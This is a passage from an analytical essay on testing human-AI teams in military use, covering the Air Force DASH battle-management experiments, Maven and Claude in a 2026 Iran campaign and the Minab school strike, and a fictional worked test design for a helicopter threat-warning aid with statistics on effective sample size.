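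Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The individual studies differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it suggests that testers should try more than one division of labour before concluding that the operator adds nothing.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force made such comparisons in three 2025 experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams in Las Vegas built AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in battle, and the managers tried the tools in simulated combat.

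Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) is the official account of the first experiment. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) covers the second, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* covers the third. The table lists the results from these releases.

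| Experiment | Task | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, from attack to rescue | Crews with tools decided seven times faster | Tools produced three times as many valid solutions as people | Error rates about equal |
| DASH 2 | Choose the best weapon system for a target | Tools took under 10 seconds | Tools produced 30 times as many as people | Accuracy about equal |
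| DASH 3 | Draw up a course of action, a sequence of steps that fits the commander's intent | Tools took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | Tools produced several per problem | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |

DASH 1 brought together American and Canadian battle managers, four companies and a team of Air Force programmers. The crews first worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment, then similar scenarios with the new tools. Because every crew used the tools second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The organisers could have measured the effect of practice by having another crew do both rounds without the tools.

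In DASH 2, six companies and one military team built tools to match weapons to targets. The published figures on speed disagree. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about 8 seconds and people 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times faster. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, put the advantage at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Claude also said the software produced ten options and people three, or about three times as many, while the official release reported a thirty-fold difference. The officials were probably counting different things, so it is clear only that the software was faster and produced more options.

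Claude added that not all the options were workable. In one example, the software recommended an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody had to read them all, but a crew would need to know whether the ranking took the weather into account.

### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

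DASH 3, held in September 2025, produced the most striking figures. American, Canadian and British personnel took part, along with six companies and a military software team. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship, and gives the same speed and quality figures as the Air Force's release.

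In the release, Ohlund described the software as "up to 90% faster", which would cut 19 minutes to just under two, but also said that it finished in under a minute. Either way, it was much faster than the crews. The Air Force did not publish how many people took part, how many plans evaluators scored or how the weaker tools performed.

The quality figures compare the best tool with the typical performance of people, and choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. Suppose seven tools each produced workable plans 80% of the time in the long run, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each. The top score would average nearly 90%. Such luck can't explain the gap between 48% and 97%, but the winning tool would probably score somewhat lower in a second experiment.

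Differences in expertise, stress and preparation matter more. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given participants problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyberspace and the sea. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had an hour for the problems, were under pressure to decide immediately, and used unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

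Human crews and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Under pressure, the crews forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best software did not. But the company behind the top tool had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. Nobody appears to have prepared the material for the crews in the same way.

The organisers also simulated weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, instead of building it fully into the simulation. So DASH 3 was a weak test of the fault that Claude described in the DASH 2 software.

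DASH 3 is good evidence that software with well-prepared data can beat people at planning quickly for unfamiliar problems. This is useful because war often requires such planning. The experiment does not show that the software would beat an experienced joint staff working on familiar problems. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

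DASH 3 also lacks the figure that matters most by the Defense Innovation Unit's standard, the share of plans that were workable among crews who used the tools. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL* that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. The published results don't show whether she is right.

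A team could easily do worse than the best tool. Suppose that a crew reviews 100 of the tool's plans, of which 97 are workable. It rejects two of the three faulty plans but also five good ones, and replaces all seven with its own plans, 48% of which are workable. The crew ends up with about 95 workable plans, two fewer than if it had accepted everything. If it had rejected only the two faulty plans, it would have had about 98. With a tool this accurate, the crew improves the result only if it rejects fewer than about one good plan for each faulty one, which takes a good sense of where the tool fails.

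### What the Air Force recorded about understanding

During DASH 2, human-performance specialists from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing recorded how well operators performed, how hard they worked and how people and machines interacted. The official accounts of the three DASH experiments do not mention testing whether crews could predict the tools' output or recognise a faulty recommendation. The specialists may have collected such data without publishing them. DASH was an experiment to develop software, so the requirements for operational tests in DoD Manual 5000.101 did not apply.

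The public evidence on how well participants understood the AI consists of their own remarks. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and said that this increased their trust in it. Trusting a tool as a starting point is reasonable if the user can find the part that needs work, but the remark doesn't show whether Nguyen could. In DASH 2, the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident. Hong and Roth's participants also became more confident when they read an AI's explanations, but they got hardly any better at predicting its behaviour.

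Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that they lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. Someone who doesn't know what a Navy destroyer can do will have trouble judging a recommendation to use one. A crew may then accept the AI's advice because they have no basis for rejecting it, and the crew's results will be good as long as the advice is good.

The participants probably understood the tools better than later users will. Developers often sat beside them during the 45-minute simulations, and some ran through the simulation themselves while battle managers explained the problem. In a May 2026 experiment that linked three kinds of AI tool, participants again gave developers feedback on the tools' logic and limitations, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Such feedback helps developers improve the software,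 but it measures a crew's understanding only if someone checks it against what the software does.

The Air Force could add such a check with little extra work. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that showed participants measurements of each trial in real time. Evaluators in DASH 3 already judged which plans were workable. They could ask each battle manager to mark the plans that looked faulty before revealing their verdict, then calculate sensitivity (d′) as for the drone analysts.

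### A simulated minefield

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, examined how changing the human's role affects results when the technology stays the same. They simulated an unmanned vehicle crossing a network of roads that may contain mines. A drone scans the road ahead, and either a human or an AI classifies the road as clear or not. The human or the AI then chooses the next road, and the process repeats until the vehicle arrives. The AI classifies quickly, but its accuracy varies greatly with the terrain. The human is slower but more consistent.

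The researchers compared human-only and AI-only operation with many ways of combining the two. In one, the human and the AI each classified the terrain they were better at classifying. In another, a human had to approve the AI's classifications. In a third, the human classified and the AI intervened only if it disagreed and was considerably more confident. For choosing roads, the human might veto the AI's choice, select from several routes or tell the AI to be cautious or aggressive.

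Both the arrangement and the environment had statistically significant effects on the results. Their interaction was also significant, which means that the effect of an arrangement depended on the environment. In an invented example, one arrangement might get the vehicle across a small map in 40 minutes and another in 50, while on a large map they take 130 and 110, so neither is better in general. In the study, a larger map with the same density of mines and the same levels of confidence greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others.

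These results support part of the case for measuring outcomes. Some combinations did not fall between the human-only and AI-only results, so testers have to test the team as a whole and cannot estimate its performance by testing its members separately. But a programme office that had tested only on the small map might have chosen the wrong arrangement for the large one, and it would have found no sign of the error in the small-map results.

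The humans in the study were also simulated. In the approval arrangement, a rule made the simulated human less demanding after each correct AI decision and more demanding after the vehicle hit a mine. Real operators may react differently. The study shows that the human's role can matter a great deal, but not which arrangement would work best with soldiers.

Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, presents the simulation as a way to decide which arrangements to test with real people. The simulation compared arrangements only by outcomes, namely the average time to cross and the number of mines encountered. Some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust between the human and the AI, which is a reason to look at operators as well as outcomes. Singh concludes that testers should examine such factors explicitly.

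### Luck and easy scenarios

Operators who don't understand an AI system can still get good results with it when the test scenarios don't require that understanding. Suppose one drone analyst accepts every label the AI gives, while another knows to check labels in snow and so gets 90% of those vehicles right instead of 60%. In clear weather, both get about 95 of 100 vehicles right. If ten of the 100 vehicles are in snow, the first analyst gets about 91 or 92 right and the second 94 or 95, a difference that a small test could easily miss. On a mission entirely over snow, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

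The drone unit's test should include more snow, as supporters of results-only testing can argue, but testers can add only conditions that they have thought of and can stage. The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 summarises CDAO's view that current test methods are inadequate because they assume that a few test points can predict a system's performance, which is untrue of AI-enabled systems. It also warns that a system trained on poor data may look effective if the test data are unrealistic too.

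It is also hard to tell from results what needs fixing. The number of missed launchers is the same whether analysts didn't know about the problem with snow, didn't notice the snow or were too busy to check the labels. A programme office could try a remedy for each cause and retest after each one, but asking the analysts a few well-chosen questions would be cheaper.

### Whether knowledge scores do any better

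Knowledge tests have similar weaknesses. Testers can score an operator's predictions only in conditions where they know what the system does, so those scores may not generalise either. A good score also doesn't guarantee good performance. Measures of situational awareness are only moderately related to performance, and the evidence on mental models and awareness of system limits is thinner and mixed. Druce and colleagues' StarCraft players understood their AI better and also won more points. Stringham and colleagues found that people could learn to anticipate a language model's errors in a task where earlier participants' answers had not improved.

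A test team with a fixed budget will often learn more from extra missions than from questioning operators, if it can stage the conditions it wants to test. Questions are worth more when it can't. For example, successful missions in clear weather, however many there are, can't show what analysts will do in smoke, but testers can ask the analysts whether they know that nobody has tried the software in smoke. Their answers don't prove what they would do, but an analyst who confidently expects the labels to be right in smoke has little reason to check them.

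### When each kind of evidence is enough

Results alone are enough to judge a human-AI team when testers can try the system in the conditions in which people will use it, when errors are frequent enough to count and easy enough to correct, and when the software won't change soon afterwards. For example, to test software that sorts archive photographs, testers can draw a random sample from the archive and have archivists alone, the software alone and the two together sort it. If the team does best, testers don't need to check whether the archivists understand how the software works.

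Bad results are also enough to reject a system, or at least the proposed way of using it, even if operators score high on tests of understanding. If analysts who score high for understanding the software still do worse on realistic missions than analysts without it, the cause may be workload or the display, and testers should check those before ordering more training.

A bad knowledge score can be enough to delay fielding when one misunderstanding could kill someone. If an officer does not know that a Patriot launcher in automatic mode will fire as soon as it is ready, the Army should correct this before the officer takes command, even if every simulated battle has gone well. But knowledge tests alone can never justify fielding, because a crew may know the right answers and have no time to use them.

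Testers need to measure both the team's results and the operators' understanding when the force relies on operators to catch rare and dangerous errors. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, so a trial with a few hundred ordinary flights would probably have had no such loss. Testers therefore have to plant rare errors, count how often crews stop them and ask the crews what they thought the system was doing. If a software update changes the system's errors, both the counts and the crews' answers become out of date. Asking crews about the changed cases can then give an early warning of problems while the test team arranges new missions.

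## Maven and generative AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

US planners used the AI-enabled Maven Smart System to prepare much of the target list for the attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven combines computer vision, the technology behind the drone unit's labels, with a large language model, a kind of AI that DoD Manual 5000.101 does not cover. The Pentagon has given figures on how fast staff worked with Maven in the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, but appears to have published nothing on how well they understood the system. The best public evidence of their understanding comes from officials' accounts of an inquiry into a strike on a school.

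### How operators used Maven

Project Maven began in 2017, and the data company Palantir became its main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a system that puts drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target. An operator can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said staff used to need eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand.

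The language model lets operators ask questions in ordinary English. It can look for patterns in thousands of detections, summarise intelligence reports and suggest courses of action. Operators can also build their own AI assistants without writing code. During the campaign, the model was Anthropic's Claude.

Published accounts disagree about Claude's part in targeting. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command, which ran the war, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. But according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude "does not directly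 create targets" and helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

Testers would need to ask operators different questions about each of these roles. If Claude ranks targets, operators should know what moves a target up the list. If it drafts legal justifications, they should know whether it ever relies on facts that are not in the file.

### Targets, speed and review

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026), Stanley puts the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. Officials quoted in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, said much of that work took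 several minutes with Maven.

These figures don't show how carefully people reviewed the targets. The number of targets Maven proposed and the number reviewers rejected would help, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published either. Rejecting 200 out of 1,200, for example, would be evidence that reviewers were looking for problems, while rejecting only two would mean either that the list was excellent or that they had too little time to examine it.

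Many people normally handle a target, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. If they had three days, a single team working around the clock and taking the targets one at a time would have had about four minutes for each. Several teams probably worked in parallel, so the time per target may have been much longer.

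Peak daily use of Maven's language tools also increased about 45-fold during the campaign and at one point reached some 20 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Operators clearly found the tools useful, but they could have used them this heavily whether their trust was well calibrated or far too high.

The most impressive evidence of Maven's value also concerns output. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That is a strong reason to want the system, but it is not evidence of whether those 20 people would have noticed a bad target.

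### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show walls separating the two by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The school also had a website.

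The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes another Bloomberg report, says Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to establish what happened. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had attacked the school and that the attack was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded the forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

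Most of what the public knows about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The officials blamed a combination of failures, including old intelligence, a rushed schedule, overreliance on AI and cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site.

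CNN's sources put more weight on a decision by commanders. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings about severely outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and had left many fixed sites unverified.

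None of these accounts shows that Maven or Claude chose the school independently. The mistaken record was already years old. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that the people who had maintained the stale data were to blame. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be right, but staff can still misuse software that works as intended.

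Cooper said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In late October it was still unpublished and AI's role remained unresolved, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports.

### What operators knew

According to Bloomberg, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear why. If Maven did not do this, their mental model was wrong in a similar way to that of an analyst who thinks the vehicle software goes blank when it is unsure, because both would take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

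A test team could have checked for this belief by asking users, "The newest image behind this target is ten years old. What will Maven show you?" Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often form ideas about them that differ from the contract terms, which is a good reason to ask the users rather than rely on the documentation.

The evidence is thin, however. The officials did not say how many people held this belief or whether any of them handled the Minab site. Their account also does not fit easily with CNN's report that databases did carry warnings. Maven may not have passed these warnings on, or it may have passed on some of them, which would make the expectation reasonable. If commanders saw the warnings and went ahead anyway, a better understanding of Maven would not have changed their decision, and they would have done well in a knowledge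 test.

Boundary awareness here means knowing how old Maven's data are as well as how accurate its models are. Some people evidently knew that the records of fixed sites were a weak point, since analysts had chosen to update other records first. One of CNN's sources called the intelligence "obviously old info". It is not public whether the planners who worked through the finished list also knew this.

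Military Times also cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. Operators need to know such figures, and preferably how accuracy varies with terrain and weather. But the figure has little bearing on Minab, where the reported error was in a database entry. A planner could have known exactly when to distrust Maven's object identifications and still have accepted the school as a military site.

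Situational awareness required planners to know what the building was in February 2026. Palantir describes Maven as offering "a live, synchronized view of the battlespace". A live map can still display a ten-year-old record, and unless the date is prominent, an operator may assume everything on the map is current. The analyst's note was somewhere in the military's systems, and recent commercial images would have shown the play markings. Planners could in principle have learned that the building was a school, but someone with a few minutes per target and only Maven's screen might not have been able to.

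Agreement among reviewers may have made the problem worse. The New Indian Express reported that investigators found confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout the targeting process. If every reviewer relied on the same record, their agreement added little evidence, like that of the two Patriot batteries in 2003.

There is no public evidence that anyone measured any of the three kinds of knowledge among Maven's operators. Stanley has said that CDAO diligently tests its AI algorithms, but those are tests of the software. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Testers may nonetheless have questioned operators thoroughly and classified the results.

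The inquiry's interviews with service members involved in the strike are probably the fullest evidence of what operators believed. CNN's sources say Central Command lets only a handful of officers see the details. If so, the instructors who train new Maven users may not learn what earlier users misunderstood.

### Open-ended tasks

The measures that work for the vehicle software need changes to work for a language model. Analysts can predict which of twelve labels will appear, but not the wording of a summary, which may differ each time they make the same request.

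Testers can instead ask how often the model's answers have a particular feature. Suppose they give the model a file whose newest document dates from 2013 and request a summary of the site 20 times. Seven summaries (35%) mention the date. The testers then ask operators how often they would expect a summary to mention it. An operator who says 90% badly overestimates the model. But with only 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%, so testers couldn't fairly mark down an operator who says 50%.

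The performance envelope is harder still, because nobody can list every question that an operator might type. The vehicle software has too many combinations of conditions to test, but their number is definite. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models have replaced those, so the rates are out of date, but the wide range suggests that testers should not assume a rate measured with one model or one set of questions will apply to another.

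One response is to define the envelope by task instead of by input. Testers might test how well the model summarises site records and how well operators judge those summaries, and treat every other use as untested. An operator with good boundary awareness would then know that nobody has tested the model's estimates of how many civilians are in a building. The weakness is that operators can move from a tested task to an untested one just by typing another sentence.

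Assistants that operators build themselves make testing harder. If one unit builds an assistant that reads only the main targeting database and another builds one that also searches public websites, the two will miss different information, even if they use the same language model. A central test of Maven can't cover assistants that don't exist yet, but it could check whether the operators who build assistants, and the colleagues who borrow them, know which sources those assistants use.

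### Fluent answers

The vehicle software displays a single word, which analysts can learn to treat as a guess, but a language model may give coordinates, an order of priority and a paragraph of reasons. Kane and Chaudhry warn that such articulate recommendations may lead operators to defer too much. Hong and Roth's experiment supports this concern, because explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

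To measure how well operators notice unsupported statements in fluently worded summaries, testers can first check every statement against the source documents. They can then ask operators which statements they would verify before acting, and calculate sensitivity (d′) with unsupported statements in place of wrong labels. The checking is laborious, but it gives testers ground truth even though there is no single correct way to summarize the documents.

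This method does not detect omissions. A checker might mark both "The site is a Revolutionary Guard facility" and "A 2013 record lists the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility" as supported by the same document, but only the second gives a planner a reason to check whether this is still true. Testers therefore also need to remove important facts, such as dates or signs of civilian use, from some summaries and ask operators what else they would want to know. Asking for the date of the latest image protects operators against many errors that no one has thought to list.

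### Models that change within weeks

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of companies with AI cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A test of operators that takes three months to plan, run and score could be out of date before it is finished.

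A more accurate model can leave users worse off if it makes errors in new places, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Those errors are harder to find in free text, because a new model will word most answers differently and someone has to judge which differences matter. Running each new model on a fixed set of files with planted problems would reduce the work, because testers could then question operators only about the kinds of problem it handles differently than the previous one did.

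Some of what operators know about Maven should remain true when its model is replaced. This includes which databases Maven uses, how old their records are and whether anything checks those records, because these depend on the system around the model. Testers could question operators about these facts less often than about the model itself.

Even these facts can change quickly. Since the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it can't correct the military's official databases. If Bloomberg's account is right, the belief that Maven flags stale information was wrong in February but is now at least partly right.

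The new check may also change how planners work. Suppose planners catch five of every ten stale records by hand and Maven catches three. If both checks continue and their results are independent, together they will catch six or seven. If planners stop checking because they think Maven does it for them, the total will fall to three. To find out which is happening, testers have to ask planners what the check covers and then watch what they do with targets it doesn't flag.

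### The case for speed

The January strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. DoD Manual 5000.101 is departmental policy rather than law, so the board could presumably waive the manual's requirement to examine whether users can predict how an AI-enabled system will behave.

Hegseth defends this approach by arguing that the Pentagon should accept more acquisition risk to lower operational risk. A system the Pentagon buys quickly may have faults, but troops who fight without it may be in greater danger. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, offers some support for this argument. He said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Delaying the software by a year for testing would keep staff working that way for another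 year.

Speed can improve judgement if staff spend the time they save on analysis. In Iran, much of that time seems to have gone into striking more targets sooner. Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming first attack, meant to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, had left less time to finalise targets. Commanders could instead have used Maven to examine fewer targets more closely.

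Stanley defends combining humans and machines by arguing that both make mistakes and each can check the other. This is plausible, but it works only if the two make different mistakes and the human knows which ones the machine makes. Planners who expect the machine to catch stale records will not catch the ones it misses.

Supporters of fielding first can also point out that real use reveals faults that no test would. One example is Palantir's new check, which has already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with it told Bloomberg. But the Pentagon could have discovered before the war that military databases contain old records, and asked planners what they thought Maven would do about them. Speed is a reasonable argument against tests that hold up a useful system for a year, but it is a poor reason to skip a short questionnaire for a few dozen users that would have taken an afternoon.

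Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were worth removing, but they argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. It missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects, and Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security neither put an office in charge of assurance nor directed money to it. They also predict that operators will learn to distrust models whose failures nobody has mapped, and will bypass them. There is little sign of that so far, since Maven's use has risen steeply. Operators who rarely find out that an answer was wrong may keep trusting the models, which is more dangerous in targeting than distrusting them.

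Witnesses raised similar concerns at a congressional hearing in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### The test office after the cuts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would normally be an independent check on major programmes that move too fast. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director's office to cut its staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. In June 2026 GAO reported that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list.

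The officials who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They said this made forces more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The officials have an interest in saying so because their office has lost most of its staff, but GAO reached the same general conclusion about the office's capacity. GAO also found that halting a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that losing secure rooms had made classified programmes harder to oversee.

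Some officials feared the services might use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, to avoid certain operational tests. GAO asked Congress to consider, among other matters, whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes.

GAO did not link these findings to Maven, and whether it has reviewed the system is not public. Maven was not yet a formal acquisition programme when the war began. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that it become one and moved its oversight to CDAO. CDAO also issues the Pentagon's guidance on testing what operators understand, so its staff know both subjects well. But they now have a stake in Maven's success, which makes an outside check on their tests more important than it was before the war.

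## A worked test of a helicopter threat-warning aid

CDAO's 2024 framework mentions a threat detector that works poorly over forest. The example test below is based on that case. The aid, the pilots and all the results are fictional, but most of the methods come from published test designs.

Suppose an army plans to fit its transport helicopters with an aid that scans the ground with cameras. When the AI model detects soldiers with a machine gun or a shoulder-fired missile, a red mark appears on the pilot's map and a tone sounds. The pilot then decides whether to turn away. The army knows the aid will miss some gun teams, and expects pilots to spot those themselves. Helmer and colleagues point out that many military systems depend on people to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check effectively whether people do.

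### What pilots need to know and where the aid fails

The test team begins with a task analysis of low-level flights. The team finds that pilots need to know that an empty map means only that the aid has detected nothing (mental model) and that the aid misses most gun teams in forest (boundary awareness). Pilots also need to notice when the helicopter is about to cross into forest or when dust has covered a camera (situational awareness).

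CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank report on how the Pentagon tests AI, recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because technical scores may not match performance on missions. So the team asks the pilots what should count as noticing that the aid has failed. They agree to count a failure as noticed if the pilot does one of three things before the helicopter comes within range of the guns: reports the gun team, turns away from it or says that the aid has missed it.

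The team then has to find out where the aid fails, which takes far more trials than pilots could fly. Helmer and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty in testing people together with AI, because tests of an AI typically rely on massive numbers of trials, while testers can get "tens of test participants" at best. The team therefore first runs the aid without pilots on 2,000 video clips from flights past soldiers with replica weapons. The aid detects 94% of the gun teams on farmland and 40% of those in forest. The team has no clips of burnt forest, so it records the aid's performance there as unknown. These results help the team choose the few dozen situations that pilots will face.

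### Choosing and training the pilots

The programme office offers its own test pilots and some instructors, who are available at once and already know the aid. Suppose instructors notice 90% of the aid's failures and ordinary pilots notice 60%. If one pilot in ten is an instructor, pilots across the force notice 63% on average. A test in which half the pilots are instructors would put the average at 75%.

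The team instead draws 12 pilots at random from the squadrons that will receive the aid, in proportion to their flying experience. The pilots take the course the army plans to give everyone, with the same instructors and hours. The aid's developers stay away, since they won't be there to answer questions in service. If the pilots finish the course with a wrong idea of the aid, that is a finding about the course, so the team shouldn't correct them before the test.

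A transport helicopter normally has two pilots. If the participants flew together, the test team would have results from six crews rather than 12 pilots, and could not tell which pilot in a crew had noticed a failure. So in the simulator, a member of the test team takes the other seat and follows a script that forbids pointing out threats. This is less realistic, but the participants fly in real pairs later.

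### Predictions and freezes

On the ground, each pilot watches 40 clips with the aid's marks removed and predicts whether the aid detected the gun team in each one. Testers score these predictions by sensitivity (d′). Pilots also estimate how often the aid detects gun teams on farmland, in forest and in burnt forest. The correct answer for burnt forest is that the rate is unknown.

Each pilot then flies three simulated missions that freeze without warning. During a freeze, the pilot answers questions such as "What is the ground like along the next two minutes of the route?" and "Which cameras are working?"

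These questions might teach pilots to expect trouble over forest, so the team has six pilots answer them before the main missions and the other six afterwards.

### Missions without questions

Each pilot flies ten more simulated missions over several days, none of them interrupted. In five missions, a gun team in forest is visible from the cockpit but does not appear on the map. The gun team has to be visible because pilots can't be expected to notice a threat that neither they nor the aid can detect.

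In these missions, the team has the simulator replay errors that the aid made on the recorded clips, instead of running the aid live, so that every pilot gets the same five failures. Porter and colleagues explain that situations people regard as the same may be different inputs to an AI. If one pilot flew slightly lower than another, a live aid might detect a gun team for one and miss it for the other.

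All ten missions also contain gun teams that the aid marks correctly. Without them, a pilot who ignored the aid could get a perfect score. Helmer and colleagues note that testers often don't account for people who overrule a machine when it is right.

After each mission, pilots fill in a short survey. Porter and colleagues recommend that testers measure at least usability, workload and trust. They warn that people who are too busy may stop monitoring a system, while people with too little to do become bored or complacent. The team therefore places two of the five failures during busy radio traffic and one after half an hour in which nothing happens.

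For comparison, another 12 pilots from the same squadrons fly the five forest missions without the aid. They spot 48 of the 60 gun teams, or 80%.

### How much 60 results can show

The pilots with the aid notice 42 of the 60 failures, or 70%. If each of the 60 results were independent of the others, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 80%. The interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. (The figures here come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for percentages.)

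But the results are not independent, because some pilots are better at noticing failures than others. Four of the pilots notice all five failures, three notice four, two notice three, one notices two, and two notice only one. A pilot who has noticed four failures will probably notice the fifth, so the fifth result adds less information than a first result from a new pilot would. The within-pilot correlation, ρ, measures how alike each pilot's results are. It is 0 when a pilot's results are no more alike than those of different pilots, and 1 when each pilot notices either every failure or none, in which case the 60 results give no more information than 12 results from different pilots would.

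For k pilots who each meet m failures,

effective sample = km ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The spread among the 12 pilots corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3, which gives

60 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 60 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 27.

The 60 results therefore contain about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval for the share of the aid's failures that pilots notice widens to about 51% to 84%. Twelve pilots also give only a rough estimate of ρ. If ρ were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 20.

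The formula also shows how best to enlarge the test. The table assumes that ρ is 0.3.

| Pilots | Failures per pilot | Results | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 27 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 32 |
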